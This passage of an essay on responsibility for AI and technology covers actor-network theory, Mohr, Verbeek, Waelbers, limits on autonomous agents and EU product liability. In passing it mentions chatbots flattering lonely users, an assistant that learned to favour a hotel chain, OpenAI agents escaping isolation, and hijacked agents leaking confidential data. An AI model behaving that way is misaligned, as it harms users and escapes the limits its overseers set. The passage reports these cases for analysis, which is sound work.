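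Developers must also decide whose reasons count. The passenger in an automated car may be late for a flight, the cyclist ahead wants plenty of room, and the manufacturer wants good reviews. Engineering cannot settle whose reasons the car ought to follow. The tracing condition also has a practical weakness, since a company could appoint a junior employee to sign off every system and then blame him when one fails. This would satisfy the condition only if he understood what he was signing, but outsiders might find that hard to check.

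### Who answers for a network?

Latour says that the various actants share responsibility for an action. In *Pandora's Hope* he redescribes them freely to show that an actant can be an individual, a group or an institution. The gunman could become "a class of unemployed loiterers", and *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* also describes the gun as something the gun lobby puts in the hands of unsuspecting children. But the first description draws attention to unemployment and the second to lobbyists, and ANT gives no reason to prefer either when somebody has to answer for the shooting.

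Sayes's concession that ANT cannot answer this question is therefore serious. In The Society Pages, Banks connects it with criticism from the anthropologist Kim Fortun, who complained in 2013 that Latour hardly mentions disasters, toxic chemicals, corporate wrongdoing or war. In these cases, people urgently want to know who was responsible. An ANT study of an accident can still help investigators, because it may identify the role of a contractor or a faulty sensor when they had considered only the driver. They will then need another theory to decide who had a duty to act differently.

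Mohr's *What Have We Done?* (2020) also argues that new technologies emerge from the combined actions of people, materials and their surroundings, but it focuses on responsibility. Engineers may plan the height of a dam carefully, for example, but its consequences also depend on rainfall, turbulence and how people use the land along the river. Mohr adds that intentions are vague and change during a project. People can also misreport them afterwards, as in an example he borrows from the sociologist Robert Merton, in which a rider thrown from his horse says he was "simply dismounting". Mohr therefore thinks it is disingenuous to plead that some consequences were "unintended", and that society and those who act in it should answer for the consequences whatever they intended.

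Mohr is right that "we didn't mean it to do that" shouldn't end an inquiry, but he gives intention too little weight. Suppose one company trains its chatbot to flatter lonely people so they will spend more time with it, while another carelessly rewards flattery without noticing. Both should help the people they have harmed, but the first has done something worse.

### Masters, parents and designers

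On the instrumental view, a maker controls a tool and passes responsibility for it to the user along with the instructions. This works for a simple product like a candle, but not for a machine that keeps learning after the sale, because no manual can list everything the machine will do.

Latour proposed a different role for developers in his essay *Love Your Monsters* (2011). He argues that Victor's crime in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* was abandoning his creature, not making it. Latour concludes that we should look after our technologies as we do our children, expecting trouble and staying to deal with it. Winner had ended *Autonomous Technology* with a similar reading of the novel more than thirty years earlier.

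This is good advice for a developer who would like to release a system and move on to the next one. But parents gradually stop supervising their children, hoping they will grow up and answer for themselves. Developers have no reason to expect that of a system with a bad goal, and may have to delete it. The comparison also gives little guidance on whether to make the creature in the first place. In the novel, Frankenstein starts building a companion for his creature and then destroys it because he fears what the pair might do.

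Verbeek (2013), in *Technology design as experimental ethics*, gives up the ambition to control technology and speaks of "governing" our relations with it. He says that ethicists should accompany the design process rather than behave like border guards who let technologies through or turn them back. They should help designers, while they can still change the design, to anticipate how a product will influence people, judge whether that influence is good, and build in the influences they want.

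He offers designers some practical questions. One, from Steven Dorrestijn, is how a technology influences people. A speed bump acts on the body, a smart energy meter gives information, and a reliable train service changes the surroundings in which people decide whether to drive. Another, from Nynke Tromp, is how strong and how visible the influence is. A car's seat belt alarm is easy to notice but easy to ignore. A building without a lift makes people take the stairs, and they may not realise that someone made that decision for them. A coffee machine in a hall gently encourages colleagues to talk.

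The designers of the step-counting watch could have used these questions. They might have thought the number on its screen harmless because it is visible and forces nobody to do anything. Asking what happens when someone sees that number every few minutes for six months could have changed their minds. Verbeek admits that such questions produce only an educated guess, and they are also less useful for finding goals that arise in training. A designer could list every way the conference assistant influences its users and still not discover that it has learned to favour one hotel chain.

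In *Technological delegation*, Waelbers (2009) focuses on what makers owe when their guesses turn out wrong. She argues that traditional ways of thinking about moral responsibility no longer work when so many results are unforeseen, and she proposes a model of "Social Role-Responsibility". Basing duties on roles is attractive because such duties can cover things people didn't choose. A lifeguard has to look out for swimmers she didn't put in the water, and a developer might likewise have a duty to look for effects it never intended. But the lifeguard knows which stretch of beach she is responsible for. Unless developers have similarly definite duties, such as testing before release and investigating complaints afterwards, responsibility for unintended effects could mean almost anything.

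### Deciding not to build

Matthias thought giving up learning machines was unrealistic. Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving up only "fully autonomous" agents, which can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They argue that risks to people grow as users hand over control. A model with little autonomy may pick the wrong tool. An agent that works in many steps can build further mistakes on the first, and a fully autonomous agent has no set limit on where its mistakes might lead. Criminals could also hijack an agent, make it send them confidential information, and use that information to ruin someone's reputation or finances.

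They acknowledge that autonomy has benefits. An agent could, for example, help a blind person find the way up a busy staircase, or organise someone's documents so that they have more time for their family. They prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control, because they think these balance benefits and risks better.

This argument holds whether or not AI agents have goals of their own, because an agent that deletes the wrong files after misreading an instruction does as much damage as one that deletes them on purpose. Developers can therefore act on the argument before philosophers agree about agency.

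It is harder to say which systems the recommendation covers. A developer could honestly describe a system as semi-autonomous and be wrong, because the limits set for it may not hold. OpenAI discovered this when its supposedly isolated agents got out. The recommendation therefore has to apply to what a system can do when it pushes against its limits, and developers need to test that before they decide how much freedom to allow.

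### Liability without blame

Courts can make a company pay for harm without deciding that anyone deserves blame. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, takes this approach to AI. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Injured people have to show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

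A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after it reaches the market. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

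The directive also makes defects easier to prove. When a product is so complex that a claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect, but a defect is likely, the court can presume one unless the manufacturer shows otherwise. This helps people harmed by neural networks whose workings they can't inspect.

Manufacturers still have defences. They can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably didn't exist when they released the product, unless the defect came from software or updates under their control. They can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may refuse to allow this defence. This second defence could become important for AI, since a developer might claim that no known test would have revealed an unintended goal.

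The parents of the child the robot dog injured could probably claim compensation under these rules. The executive stranded on the 34th floor could not, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. A company such as Hugging Face could not claim either, because only natural persons can.

Even a successful claim for compensation can leave open whether anyone was to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some forms of legal liability require only a causal connection, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention and the opportunity to act differently. A family may therefore receive money for a death without any court finding that somebody did wrong. Matthias deliberately discussed moral and legal responsibility together, which made the responsibility gap look wider than it is, because the law can provide much of the missing compensation even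 when nobody can be found guilty.

Politicians can also demand an explanation from a company. In the 2026 case involving an OpenAI agent and the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, OpenAI rather than the agent answered to parliament. An AI agent can give an account of what it did, perhaps an accurate one, but it can't compensate anyone or promise that its developers will train the next model differently.
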